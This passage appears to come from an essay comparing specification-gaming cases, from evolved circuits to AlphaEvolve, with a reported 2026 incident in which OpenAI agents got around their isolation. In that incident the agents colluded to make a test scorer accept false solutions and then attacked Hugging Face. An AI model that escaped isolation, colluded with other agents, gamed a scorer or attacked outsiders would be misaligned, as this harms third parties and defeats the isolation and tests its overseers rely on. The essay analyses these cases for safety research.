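In July 2026, about 1,200 tool-using agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Seven hundred of them later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. These figures come from the August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as quoted in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents worked together for days to get a test's scorer to accept false solutions.

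The table sets this beside the other cases.

| Case | Criterion | Candidates tested | Result | Agent? | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | different output for two tones | about 250,000 | worked, within a narrow range of temperatures | no | nobody |
| Bird and Layzell's oscillators | strong, steady output | 20 runs, each testing many | 10 oscillators, some radio receivers | no | nobody |
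| Aircraft brake | low strain in a simulator | not given | force too large for the simulator | no | pilots, if anyone had installed it |
| Ofria's programs | no faster copying during a test | not given | slow copying only during the test | no | nobody |
| Drug search | predicted toxicity | 40,000 proposed | candidate poisons | no | anyone exposed, if somebody had made them |
| AlphaEvolve | a score for each task | not given | new mathematics, faster software | borderline | users, if a scorer missed a fault |
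| Memory programs | a language model's results with limited memory | over 1,000 iterations | two false winners | borderline | users, if nobody had noticed |
| OpenAI's agents | success in a test | about 1,200 agents, attempts unknown | attack on another company | yes | Hugging Face and its users |

At first sight, this strongly supports the view that the danger comes from agency. The searches without agents deleted some test files and crashed some students' programs in about thirty years, whereas the agents attacked an outside company within a week.

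The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of agency, though, because the agents also ran on far more capable models than anything available to Thompson or Feldt, and they could affect other people's computers. Feldt's controllers were harmless because they stayed in a simulator, not because they lacked goals. Access alone can make a search dangerous, as the evolution of antibiotic resistance shows.

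Searches with and without agents also went wrong for much the same reason. A scorer accepted things that its makers would have rejected, and the process found them. To that extent, the intrusions fit Veedrac's view that agents merely carry out what strong optimisation finds.

But agency probably helped to find the plan as well as carry it out. The agents worked together for days, and most of their steps would have earned nothing on their own. Blind trial and error is very bad at finding such sequences. Ofria's programs, by contrast, got past their test one rewarded step at a time, over many generations. This difference supports the critics who think it misleading to separate agency from optimising power, but it fits Wentworth's view of efficient optimisers equally well.

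AlphaEvolve is the closest to a fair comparison. It uses strong language models, runs the code they write, and has been in use for well over a year, and none of these reports describes it harming an outsider. This supports the doubters only moderately, because users give AlphaEvolve problems whose solutions a scorer can measure well, and breaking into another company's computers would not improve its score on a problem such as arranging spheres.
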